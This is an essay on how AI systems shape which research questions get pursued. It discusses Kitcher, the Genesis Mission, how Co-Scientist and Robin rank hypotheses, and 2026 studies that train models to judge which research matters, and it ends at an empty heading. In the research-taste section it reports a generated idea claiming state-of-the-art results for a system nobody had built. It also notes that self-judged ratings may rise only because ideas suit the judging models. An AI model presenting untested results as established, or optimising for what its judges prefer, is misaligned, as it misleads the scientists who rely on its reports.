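Even when everyone agrees on the question, somebody has to decide how many people should try each method of answering it. Kitcher imagines a community of chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. One method is likely to succeed if enough of them pursue it, while the other is risky but might give the answer quickly. A large enough community does best to divide its members between the two, even though every chemist would name the same method as the better one.

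The table uses invented numbers for ten chemists, and assumes that whether one method succeeds has no bearing on whether the other does.

| Chemists on the safe method | Chemists on the risky method | Chance the safe method succeeds | Chance the risky method succeeds | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 70% | 0% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 68% | 20% | 74.4% |
| 7 | 3 | 66% | 27% | 75.2% |
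| 6 | 4 | 64% | 32% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 60% | 35% | 74.0% |

The best division puts six chemists on the safe method and four on the risky one. High-minded chemists might arrange this themselves, with each newcomer joining whichever method needed help most. Kitcher thinks such people are rare, but that rivalry can produce a division nearly as good.

Suppose that all the chemists want a prize for finding the structure, and that each one's chance of winning is roughly the chance that the method succeeds divided by the number of people using it. If all ten use the safe method, each has a 7% chance. The first to switch to the risky method would have a 12% chance, so switching makes sense. With eight on the safe method and two on the risky one, the chances are 8.5% and 10%, so another chemist switches. With seven and three, they are 9.4% and 9%, and nobody can gain by moving. Although none of the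 chemists was trying to help the group, they stop only one switch short of the best division and together have a 75.2% chance of success.

Kitcher warns against drawing a general policy from this. The calculation works because the chemists share one definite goal. Over a longer period, new discoveries change what people consider significant, so a division of labour that looked ideal at the start may look poor later. The desire for credit can also do harm, for example by encouraging researchers to rush to conclusions that suit popular prejudices.

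### When the investigators are copies of one model

Now suppose the ten chemists are copies of one AI model. Kitcher points out that scientists who reason by the same rules from the same evidence will all reach the same opinion. Human scientists rarely fit this description, because they have had different teachers and read different papers. Copies of a model could come much closer to it. If all ten judge the safe method to be better and don't want a personal prize, they may all choose it.

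A manager can easily fix this case by telling six copies to use the safe method and four to use the risky one, since the copies have no careers to protect. The manager could even do slightly better than the rival chemists did. But this requires somebody to know that both methods exist. If the model seldom suggests the best approach, all ten copies may miss it.

Using models from different companies may not add much variety to the hypotheses they produce. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models from four companies 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology. Each model wrote ten new hypotheses extending each paper. In materials science, hypotheses from the same model had an average similarity in meaning of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for hypotheses from different companies' models. In biology, the figures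 were 0.76 and 0.69.

They also estimated that ten materials hypotheses from a single model contained about 2.9 distinct ideas, while ten from ten different models contained only 3.6. For biology, the number rose from 2.6 with one model to 3.1 with ten.

Bisht and colleagues attribute this partly to models learning from published papers, which leave out most failed experiments. They also blame later training, which rewards answers that human raters prefer, because raters tend to favour familiar ideas. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because every model read the same paper before suggesting how to extend it. Ten scientists who had just read that paper might also have had only three or four ideas between them. The main comparison was between models, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

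Developers can reply that they could make the systems vary by giving each copy different papers to read, telling some copies to assume that the leading theory is wrong, or training models on different data. Bisht and colleagues cite a result that makes the last option look promising. A model that had learned from chemists' unpublished failures chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did.

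They are more sceptical about adding agents that criticise and rank hypotheses, because such agents can choose only among ideas the underlying model has already produced. In one evaluation they cite, the choice of model explained 41.4% of the variation in systems' task performance, and the surrounding software explained 1.5%. Those figures measure success, not variety, so they are only indirect evidence. Developers who claim their agents think differently could repeat the hypothesis experiment and count the distinct ideas.

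Variety also matters for catching mistakes, because copies of the same model may all miss the same flaw. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, warns that this can happen at every stage when related models propose the hypothesis, design the experiment and check the result. If developers then train new models on the published result, the mistake can influence later research.

### Whether AI draws research towards what is easy to measure

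There is already some evidence of how using AI in research affects people's choice of subject. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers. According to Physics World, they covered physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine from 1980 to 2025. A language model identified the papers in which researchers had used AI. When checked against experts' labels, it had an F1-score of 0.875, where 1 would mean it had found every AI paper and wrongly included none.

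Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier than those who did not. But the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that AI adoption shrank the range of topics scientists studied by 4.63% and reduced engagement between scientists by 22%. Hao and colleagues found that research using AI moves towards the areas with the most data.

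These are associations, and ambitious scientists may both adopt new tools early and publish more. A 4.63% contraction is also small beside a threefold difference in output. Its direction is still worrying, because it suggests that rivalry may not spread researchers out as it did in Kitcher's example. The chemists in that example left the crowded method because there was only one prize to share. But a scientist who joins a crowded field with plenty of data may gain citations, because more people work there who could cite the work.

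Bisht and colleagues argue more broadly from these findings that AI draws research towards whatever people can quantify. They call this the McNamara fallacy, in which institutions measure what is easy to measure, ignore the rest and eventually act as if the rest did not exist. AI systems need a numerical score to improve against, so researchers who want to use them look for problems that have one.

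Their main example is the search for a solid electrolyte, the material that carries ions between a battery's electrodes. AI can generate candidates that should conduct ions well, but a useful electrolyte must also be stable where it touches other parts and practical to manufacture, and preferably easy to recycle. Somebody has to judge which of these properties is limiting progress. A team may choose conductivity mainly because it is the easiest property to give to the AI.

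This account plausibly explains how a tool can distort a research agenda without judging significance. But the study of 41.3 million papers shows research moving towards fields with plenty of data, and such a field can still address its most important problem. Human funders have the same weakness when they reward researchers for the number of papers they publish.

An AI tool can also make neglected subjects easier to study. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after AlphaFold predicted the structures of proteins that nobody had worked out in the laboratory, basic research on these proteins rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. They found no such shift in early-stage drug development, though it may come later.

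The two studies are compatible. If scientists choose topics that have data available, a tool that only analyses existing data will tend to concentrate them on fewer topics, while one that supplies missing data can spread them out. Funders could therefore pay for data on neglected questions before they pay for agents to analyse it, though somebody would still have to decide which of those questions to fund.

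### The Genesis Mission

The largest current attempt to organise AI research around a mission is the Genesis Mission, which the US Department of Energy announced in late 2025. Jeannot describes a plan to connect supercomputers, AI systems and quantum technologies across the department's 17 national laboratories, with Nvidia and OpenAI among its partners. AI agents would propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret the results and suggest next steps. The work covers energy, materials, biotechnology, nuclear security, quantum computing and electricity grids, and the stated aim is to double scientific productivity within ten years.

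Rick Stevens, one of its main architects, has compared its ambition to that of the Apollo programme and its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Anyone could check whether those missions had met their goals, such as landing people on the moon, but productivity is harder to check. If managers counted papers, agents could reach the target by writing twice as many, even if nobody learned more that mattered. The target also doesn't specify how to divide the effort between goals such as better batteries and nuclear security.

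Jeannot's main criticism of Genesis is that a few political and industrial leaders set its priorities. Thousands of researchers in hundreds of institutions normally pursue questions that no committee has endorsed, and he credits this with discoveries such as penicillin and the link between a stomach bacterium and ulcers. He says that climate science is not among Genesis's priorities, and that its absence reflects the views of the administration that designed the programme.

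He expects such omissions to last longer than the government that made them. Once the best equipment is devoted to certain questions, research on others will be slower and less visible, and so harder to fund. This is Kitcher's ratchet on a national scale. A later government could change the priorities, but it would inherit laboratories, data and partnerships that suit the old ones.

The list of surprising discoveries is weaker evidence than it looks, because it leaves out all the unplanned research that led nowhere. Research can also neglect important problems without a mission, as the diseases of the poor show. A mission's priorities are at least public, so a critic can point out that climate science is missing and voters can hold someone responsible. It is much harder to hold anyone responsible when the same gap results from thousands of separate grants.

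The danger is greatest if one mission becomes the main way to access powerful AI. A climate scientist loses little when Genesis leaves out her subject if she can use equally good systems elsewhere. Otherwise, the mission's priorities determine much of what she can study.

### What carries over to AI

Polanyi wanted researchers to be free to choose their next steps, and this freedom suits AI agents well. An agent can read a new result within minutes and change its plan, an advantage that would be wasted if a manager had to approve every change. Polanyi also trusted scientists to choose which problems to work on, partly because he thought the public shared their interests. Letting agents make that choice would need some other justification.

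Funders who back a researcher usually rely on her track record. An AI model can have a track record too, but all its copies share it, so backing a thousand copies doesn't diversify a funder's risk. The record also belongs to a particular version of the model, and the next version may have different strengths.

Peer review carries over to AI research only if the reviewers differ from the system whose work they judge. Polanyi described scientific authority as spread across chains of people with overlapping expertise, each of whom knows something the others do not. Ten copies of a model may judge work no better than one. Using different models would help somewhat, though the hypothesis experiment suggests that people should not assume they are independent.

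Grants to people also pay to train researchers, which grants to agents do not. Jeannot points out that a doctoral supervisor passes on a sense of which questions are worth asking, and that students can go on to teach others. If a university replaced its students with agents, it might get results sooner, but in thirty years fewer people would be able to judge what the agents were doing. Funders would have to pay for that training separately.

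A mission gives AI agents a goal that comes from outside the system and that accountable people can revise. It also lets managers assign agents to rival methods, which is useful when the agents would otherwise all choose the same one. But managers can assign agents only to methods they know about, and can pursue only goals that somebody has thought of. A funder that relied on missions alone would probably have had no reason to pay for the work that led to relativity. To support such work, a funder would need to reserve some money for questions outside its missions and let a varied group of people choose them.

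Missions also need critics whom their leaders cannot silence. Kitcher was a member of the Human Genome Project's working group on ethical, legal and social implications. The Nation reports that the group's chair resigned after the project's leaders refused to authorise a critical study of behavioural genetics. The group could question the consequences of the research but depended on the people whose priorities it might criticise. Reviewers of an AI research programme would have the same problem unless they had their own budget, access to the agents' records and the right to publish what they found.

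## How AI co-scientist systems rank hypotheses

US national laboratories have been trying out Google's Co-Scientist as part of the Genesis Mission, according to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026). The system can explore thousands of directions for a single research goal, far more than anyone would read, so its ranking of hypotheses largely determines which ideas people consider.

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues first described the system in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, a preprint from February 2025. They published a later version of the work, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, in Nature on 19 May 2026. Both papers report tests of a system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 models.

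### From a goal to a list

A goal can be one sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. Suppose a malaria team asks which existing drugs might kill the parasite in the liver, and adds that it can only run tests on cells. Co-Scientist turns this into a configuration, which sets out the team's preferences and constraints and the criteria for judging hypotheses. A Supervisor agent then divides the work among six kinds of agent, each of them a Gemini model with its own instructions:

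1. The Generation agent receives the goal, searches the literature and writes hypotheses. One of its methods is to simulate a debate among experts, who propose several ideas, criticise them and settle on a refined version.
2. The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. A quick check without web search removes the obviously flawed ones, and the rest get a full review with search. The agent can also split a hypothesis into its assumptions and check each one separately.
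3. The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, so that the system can group near-duplicates and set close rivals against each other.
4. The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and gives each one a rating.
5. The Evolution agent takes the top-ranked hypotheses and combines them, simplifies them or deliberately moves away from them. Its results enter the tournament as new hypotheses and the originals stay in, so a bad revision cannot replace a good idea.
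6. The Meta-review agent looks for patterns in the reviews and comparisons, sends advice to the other agents, and finally writes an overview for the scientist.

The agents run repeatedly and in parallel. The Supervisor keeps statistics on what is succeeding, such as whether new ideas do better than revisions of old ones, and uses them to decide which agents to run next. The scientist can change the goal along the way, review hypotheses, or add their own, which then compete with the system's.

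### The tournament

The Ranking agent uses Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200. Before a match between hypotheses A and B, the ratings imply an expected score for A, which is roughly its chance of winning:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. After the match, A's rating changes according to how far the result differed from what the ratings implied:

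new rating of A = R_A + K × (result − expected score)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. K is 32 here, a value chosen for illustration. If two new hypotheses meet, both rated 1200, each has an expected score of 0.5. The winner rises to 1200 + 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 1216, and the loser falls to 1184.

An unexpected result changes the ratings more than an expected one. A hypothesis rated 1400 has an expected score of 0.76 against one rated 1200, so it gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat.

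With these formulas, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating is always 1200, regardless of the hypotheses' quality. A rating of 1400 means only that a hypothesis did well against the others in its own tournament. It may still not be worth testing, and it may matter less than a hypothesis rated 1300 in a tournament about another disease.

The Ranking agent decides matches between top-ranked hypotheses by simulating a scientific debate of several turns and then naming a winner. Lower-ranked pairs get a single comparison, which needs less computation. The debates help reduce the effect of the order in which the model reads the two hypotheses. The agent gives new and high-ranking hypotheses priority for matches and is more likely to pair similar ones.

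Elo works best when the judge's preferences are consistent. Suppose the judge prefers A to B because A is newer, B to C because B is easier to test, and C to A because C is more plausible. No ranking fits all three results, so the final order depends partly on which matches take place and when. Kitcher's deliberators had the same problem when their preferences among the lists formed a cycle and no list won the vote. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has limitations and cite a study of this one, but they consider Elo a good enough guide to relative quality.

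### How wins and losses shape new ideas

The tournament also influences which hypotheses the system writes next. The Meta-review agent summarises why hypotheses tend to win or lose. The system adds this summary to the other agents' instructions for the next round, so the model doesn't need to be retrained.

Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a search for drugs to treat ALS, a disease that destroys nerve cells. A drug is unlikely to help if it cannot pass from the blood into the brain, but perhaps only 90% of reviews would identify this problem in a particular candidate. Once the Meta-review agent points it out, all later reviews should include a check for it.

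In the malaria example, hypotheses about mosquito behaviour might keep losing because the team can only test cells. The Generation agent would then propose fewer of them, as the team would want. But the same process can strengthen a preference that nobody stated. If the judge slightly favours proteins that many papers discuss, each round may contain fewer ideas about obscure proteins, and the scientist will see only the final list. The system has some protection against this because the Generation agent uses the advice selectively and the Evolution agent has instructions to try unconventional ideas.

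### What each criterion judges

By default, Co-Scientist looks for hypotheses that fit the goal and are plausible, new, testable and safe. Users can change these criteria or add to them.

Fit to the goal concerns derived significance. The malaria team supplied the goal and can ask the system to explain how a hypothesis about a liver enzyme would serve it. Plausibility is how likely the hypothesis is to be true. Testability depends on the team's equipment and budget, so it belongs with the costs of research.

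In the preprint, Gottweis and colleagues explain that the system filters out hypotheses it classifies as unsafe before the tournament and does not show them to users. An auditor could search the system's activity logs for promising ideas that it had wrongly removed, but the scientist who set the goal would not know to ask about them.

Ranking hypotheses by novelty applies a standard that the research team may not share. A child with malaria gains as much from an old idea as from a new one. It makes sense to avoid repeating finished work, but many published ideas have never been properly tested. Google's developers made novelty a central aim because other AI tools already summarise existing knowledge. That is a sensible reason to build a different product, but it does not show that a new hypothesis is the best one for a patient.

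The default criteria do not include importance. The debates between leading hypotheses focus on novelty, correctness and testability, and a prediction about how often the letter "e" appears in a particular library could do well on all three. It would lose because it has nothing to do with malaria. This supports the defenders of human direction, since the ranking separates what matters from what does not mostly by relevance to the goal that a person supplied.

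The research goal can determine which hypotheses count as important only if it is specific. Google DeepMind describes the tournament as a way to find "the most impactful" directions, and the system has to justify the importance of each research area it recommends in the final overview. If the team asks for "worthwhile research on malaria", the system has to decide whether preventing deaths matters more than explaining how the parasite evolved. It will presumably rely on what researchers have treated as important in the scientific literature. The team could reduce this problem by stating its priorities or, if the software allowed it, by checking the configuration before the tournament begins.

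### How one criterion can reverse the order

Suppose the malaria team's system compares two hypotheses. Hypothesis A is that a cheap drug for another disease, which a small study has linked to malaria, also kills the parasite in the liver. Hypothesis B is that blocking a protein nobody has studied in this context would do the same. The scores below are invented, and adding them up is a simplification, because the real Ranking agent chooses between hypotheses through debate or direct comparison.

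| Criterion | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the goal | 8 | 8 |
| Plausibility | 8 | 6 |
| Testability | 8 | 6 |
| Novelty | 3 | 9 |
| Total with novelty | 27 | 29 |
| Total without novelty | 24 | 20 |

B wins if novelty counts; otherwise A wins. If both start at 1200 and K is 32, the winner rises to 1216 points and the loser falls to 1184. The gap can then grow, because the winner is more likely to get further matches and the Evolution agent may write new hypotheses based on it. The team might never learn that a cheap drug was the better candidate by the team's own standards.

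In its experiments on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, Google changed the criterion for which drugs Co-Scientist could propose. At first, the drugs could have earlier evidence supporting them. Experts selected five, and three inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The researchers then told Co-Scientist to propose only drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against this cancer. Experts selected three, and one inhibited the cells. Eight drugs are far too few to establish a difference in success rates, but the new criterion produced an entirely different set of drugs to test.

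### What the tests measured

Google's tests of Co-Scientist mostly address whether its hypotheses are correct. Only the expert ratings bear directly on significance.

| Test | Result | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions with known answers | The top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time | Correctness |
| Elo ratings on 203 research goals | Later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones | The system's own standards |
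| Expert ratings on 11 goals | 3.64 out of 5 for novelty, 3.09 for impact | Significance |
| Oncologists' ratings of 78 drug proposals | Mostly favourable | Significance and feasibility |
| Drugs for leukaemia | 3 of 5 worked in cells, then 1 of 3 | Correctness |
| Targets for liver scarring | Drugs for 2 of 3 targets worked in small liver-like tissues | Correctness |
| How certain genes spread between bacteria | The top hypothesis matched an unpublished finding | Correctness |

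The science questions came from the hardest part of GPQA, a multiple-choice test written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Gottweis and colleagues sorted the system's answers into bands of 50 Elo points and found that answers in higher bands were more often correct. This is useful evidence that the tournament can identify correct answers. But someone had already chosen the questions, and each one had an answer, so the test does not show whether the tournament can also identify which questions are worth asking.

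In a separate test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Reflection agent's reviews had a limited ability to distinguish correct GPQA answers from incorrect ones. Its AUC was 0.651, which means it would score a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agent also needed web search to judge novelty. It gave previously published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. Gottweis and colleagues expect newer models to improve the system.

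The rise in ratings over 203 goals is harder to interpret, because the same family of models writes the hypotheses and judges them. The advice from each round also gives the models that write hypotheses information about what the judging models rate highly. Ratings may therefore rise because later hypotheses are better, or only because they fit the judging models' preferences. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) describes the improvement as "self-rated". The preprint also warns that the rating may favour features that do not match scientists' preferences or the accuracy of the results. The same caution applies to the finding that Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually had higher ratings than the experts' best guesses.

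In the most direct test of significance, experts rated hypotheses for goals they had written themselves, without knowing which system had produced each one. They were to give high impact scores to work that addressed important open questions and could advance understanding or lead to practical uses. Co-Scientist scored higher than three ordinary AI models, but its impact score of 3.09 is close to the middle of the scale. Its average rank was 2.36 out of four, where 1 is best. Each system would average 2.5 if the experts had no preference, so Co-Scientist's lead was small. Gottweis and colleagues say that reliable conclusions require larger studies.

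An oncologist first removed Co-Scientist's proposals that seemed clinically implausible. Six other oncologists, all at one institution, mostly agreed that the remaining proposals were significant, innovative and feasible. Their ratings therefore show that Co-Scientist and a human expert together produced a good list.

### What the laboratory results add

KIRA6, the one successful drug without earlier evidence against leukaemia, was very potent against one type of leukaemia cell, halving its growth at a concentration of 10 nanomolar. Halving the growth of non-cancerous control cells required 180 nanomolar. But the same effect required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar in two other types of leukaemia cell, so a dose high enough to affect them would also harm the control cells. The hypothesis was partly right, and a doctor would need to know which patients it applied to.

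Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports that five were synergistic in one type of leukaemia cell, meaning the drugs did more together than their separate effects would suggest. Three were synergistic in another type, and only two in both. None of these experiments involved patients, and Gottweis and colleagues stress that success in cells does not guarantee success in the clinic.

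In the test on bacteria, Co-Scientist had to explain how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic-resistance genes from one species to another, reach so many species. A research group had already found the answer but had not yet published it. Within two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched the group's finding that these pieces of DNA attach to the tails of many different phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria.

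The success is striking, but the researchers gave Co-Scientist a lot of help. They chose a question they knew had an interesting answer and supplied two relevant papers. The title of one already stated that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails. Co-Scientist still had to work out that using tails from different phages would explain the wide range of species they are found in. It ranked this idea above four other lines of research, which is good evidence that it can pick a promising explanation once people have picked the problem.

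### What scientists delegate

In the leukaemia study, an expert needed less than an hour to write the goal and about three hours to review the results and select candidates. For the first set of drugs, oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked candidates using their own criteria, such as whether a drug affected several processes that help the cancer return.

The oncologists made the final choice, but only among the drugs on the list. If an effective drug ranked 31st, they could not choose it. Co-Scientist had the same role as an adviser who decides which options a citizens' panel will hear about.

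This kind of delegation is normal in science. A professor may ask a student to read 200 papers and bring back the ten best ideas, and the student's taste will affect the result. But the professor usually knows the student and can ask why an idea is missing. Co-Scientist's users can read the reasons it gives for its rankings, though they would have to look for the ideas it ranked low.

Google could make the delegation easier to check by showing users how the list changes when novelty counts for less, and by adding a few randomly chosen hypotheses from lower in the ranking. If experts often preferred the random ones, the tournament would be using the wrong standards. Reviewing five extra hypotheses would take up some of the time that the ranking saves, but far less than the months in the laboratory that a mistaken ranking could waste.

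### Robin

FutureHouse, a non-profit, published its own system, Robin, in Nature on the same day. Robin uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026). In the preprint *Robin* (2025), people asked the system to find treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness.

Robin proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye to engulf and clear material. It suggested drugs that might do this, analysed the results of laboratory tests, and used the findings in the next round. Ripasudil had the strongest effect of the compounds tested. Researchers had previously suggested drugs of this class for other eye diseases, including wet macular degeneration. According to the preprint, Robin was the first to propose them for dry macular degeneration on the basis of this effect.

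Co-Scientist's tournament ranks hypotheses by a model's judgment, while the laboratory measurements in Robin's cycle provided a ranking that did not depend on one. The measurements are a better check on correctness, but they do less to settle significance, because the drug that performed best in the test could still be useless if clearing away more material has little effect on patients' sight. People chose the disease, but Robin proposed which process to improve, and this determined what counted as success in the experiment.

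People also had to write careful instructions to get reliable results from the agent that analysed Robin's data. Clinical Laboratory International reports the developers' estimate that Robin cut the mental work in one discovery cycle from about 900 hours to less than two. The estimate does not show whether a person who spent 900 hours on the problem would have chosen a better process to study.

### Whether good science needs people

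The developers of both systems say they designed them to work with scientists, not to replace them. Alongside the two papers, Nature published an editorial titled "Why AI cannot do good science without humans". That is a stronger claim than the developers make, since they describe a design choice that they could later change. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that Co-Scientist could eventually be combined with an automated laboratory into an autonomous system that generates hypotheses, tests them and learns from the results.

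Other writers give reasons for the stronger claim. A philosopher argues in Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress* that AI models learn from human scientists, and that their lack of common sense can lead them to recommend unrealistic or irrelevant experiments. A commentary in Stuff argues that AI clearly cannot be trusted to do the whole process of science, citing growing numbers of papers of declining quality.

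These are good reasons to keep checking the systems' work, but both could weaken as the technology improves. Robin already revises its ideas in response to new experiments as well as published papers. The philosopher's complaint about common sense would not apply to a system that rarely recommended irrelevant experiments, though such a system would still need a goal.

Schaffner and Torgler argue in *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement* that as AI makes papers and code abundant, the scarce skills will be choosing questions, recognising failure and making decisions that others can audit. A better tournament might do the first two well, but somebody would still have to answer for the choice. If the malaria team spends its whole budget on hypothesis B, the foundation that funded the work can ask the team's leader why novelty counted for so much, and the leader would need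 a better answer than that B had the highest rating.

A scientist's approval of the list does not guarantee that anyone can give a better reason for the choice than the ranking. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* argues that the hard question is how people can remain meaningfully engaged, not just whether they are present. The oncologists who chose five drugs from 30 could explain their choice because they applied their own criteria. A scientist who took the first five would also have been "in the loop", but the ranking would have determined the choice.

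## Whether models can learn which research matters

The malaria team's leader could defend a ranking more easily if the model behind it could tell important research from unimportant research. In 2026 several groups tried to teach models this skill or measure it, usually calling it research taste or scientific taste. Nobody has a list of correct answers to train on, so each group had to choose a proxy for significance, and most chose what scientists went on to cite or publish.

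### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it is expected to receive. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had far more citations.

Tong and colleagues trained a language model, which they call Scientific Judge, to read the two titles and abstracts, reason about them and predict which paper would have more citations. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and training made the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

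A model could do well by chance if it favoured whichever paper came first, so the researchers showed each test pair in both orders and gave credit only if the model picked the more-cited paper both times. On 1,000 pairs, their best model scored 69.7% before training and 82.7% after. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, scored 81.6%. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were published after its training data ended.

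Tong and colleagues tested whether the model had learned only to recognise well-known research groups or fashionable topics. They used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year, and 245 pairs on closely similar topics. Training still improved scores on these pairs by 8 to 12 percentage points, so neither explanation accounts for the whole gain. A version trained only on computer science also improved in physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%.

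This is good evidence that a model can predict which papers scientists will cite. The next step was to use those predictions to produce new ideas. A second model, Scientific Thinker, reads a paper and proposes a follow-up study. Its training repeats four steps:

1. The generator writes several ideas based on the same paper.
2. Scientific Judge compares each idea with every other.
3. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If there are four ideas, one that beats two of the other three earns 2/3.
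4. Training makes the generator more likely to write ideas like those that earned above-average rewards.

This resembles Co-Scientist's tournament, except that the results change the model itself and not just its instructions.

Three other AI models then compared the trained generator's ideas with those of the same model before training, and chose the new ones 81.5% of the time. But Tong and colleagues also trained a generator using a judge not trained on citation data, and its ideas won 73.0% of the time. A generator that had not improved would win about 50% of the time, so 23 of the 31.5 points of improvement did not require citation data. The generator may mostly have learned to produce ideas that AI judges rate highly. Nobody carried out the studies it proposed, so we don't know whether scientists would cite them.

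### Better ideas for a fixed goal

A judge that compares papers with different aims may learn which aims are popular. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, raise this objection and try to separate an idea from the goal it serves. They used AI to extract a research goal and an idea, but not the results, from each of about 100,000 computer science papers. They divided each paper's citations by its age and sorted the papers into five levels. For example, a ten-year-old paper with 100 citations averages 10 a year, which puts it in the middle level.

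The researchers used half of the papers to train a model to predict the level from the goal and the idea. It was exactly right 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. They used the other half to train a generator, first to imitate published ideas and then to write ideas with a high predicted level. Keeping the halves separate made it harder for the generator to benefit from papers that the first model had memorised.

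For the final test, Kale and colleagues used about 7,500 goals held out of training and evaluators that had played no part in it. Each evaluator read a goal, the published idea and a generated idea, then judged whether the generated idea was impactful compared with the published one. The table shows how often they judged that it was.

| Evaluator | Before training | After imitating papers | After training for impact |
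|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority of the three | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

All three evaluators favoured the final version, but their estimates of its success rate varied so much that the percentages mean little on their own. Using separate evaluators only partly removes the test's circularity, because they are also language models and may share the first model's bias toward certain kinds of writing. One idea that counted as impactful describes a system for detecting fake faces as achieving state-of-the-art performance on two datasets, although nobody had built the system.

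In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a separate quality checker to lower the reward when an idea presents expected results as established, repeats earlier work or would be of little value even if it succeeded. To learn taste from individuals instead of citations, they had two PhD researchers and three AI models each rate 2,000 ideas, then trained a separate reward model to copy each rater's preferences.

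One generator was trained to produce ideas that GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the three AI models, would choose. In 69 of 76 comparisons, Terra chose this generator's ideas over those from a version without the quality checks. So a high score from a model that imitates a judge's preferences may not be enough to ensure that the judge will choose an idea.

The experiment also shows how much taste can vary. A reward model trained on the second PhD researcher's ratings correctly ordered 80% of the pairs of ideas that this researcher had ranked. One trained on ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5 got 46% right, about the same as guessing. The two researchers preferred the generators tailored to them over GPT-4.1 in 36 of 60 comparisons, a modest lead in a small sample.

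### Comparing AI proposals with a research community

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems choose the same research that people do. They collected the literature published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing, including code generation and automated research. Agents based on six language models searched this literature and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. Zhong and colleagues then compared the proposals with papers that researchers published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

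Citation matching measures how far the reference lists overlap. If a proposal cites 20 papers, a published paper cites 40 and they have 10 in common, they share 10 of the 50 distinct papers cited, an overlap of 20%. Each proposal is compared with its closest published paper, and each published paper with its closest proposal. For idea matching, an AI judge compares the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Agreement on something that papers rarely share, such as the approach, counts for more.

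Human researchers also differ from one another, so Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against each other to set a human level. On average, the proposals reached about 26% of that level for citations and 18% for ideas. Telling agents more about their field made little difference, and neither did letting two of the models write up to 17 times as many proposals. The human authors had an advantage, since they could read new work as it appeared in 2026.

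Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents find the directions a community pursues but fail to turn them into the same concrete approaches. Their figures only partly support this. In machine learning systems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the six models, missed most of the problems as well as the approaches. Its proposals shared a problem with fewer than 2% of the published papers, whereas 28% of those papers shared a problem with another paper.

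A proposal that matches no paper could be a good idea that everyone else has neglected. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had 11 experienced reviewers rate 96 proposals and 96 published papers from 0 to 100, without telling them which was which. Half of the proposals matched a paper.

| Documents | Contribution | Expected success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 54.0 | 70.7 | 49.5 |
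| Proposals that matched a paper | 45.5 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| Proposals that matched no paper | 45.1 | 46.6 | 37.9 |

Zhong and colleagues infer that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. Reviewers expected these proposals to succeed less often than the matched ones, but rated their contribution almost the same. Contribution is the closest of these ratings to significance, so the unmatched proposals look riskier but not less worthwhile, and King's portfolio could include some of them.

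The comparison with published papers has two further weaknesses. Reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, so they often guessed the source. Published papers also have an unfair advantage on expected success, because researchers are less likely to publish approaches that failed.

Matching a community's ideas is a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most ideas but got the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and got 46.9, close to the rating of the published papers. The results also provide little evidence about the most capable systems, since the six did not include models such as GPT-6 Astra.

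### When AI chooses the question

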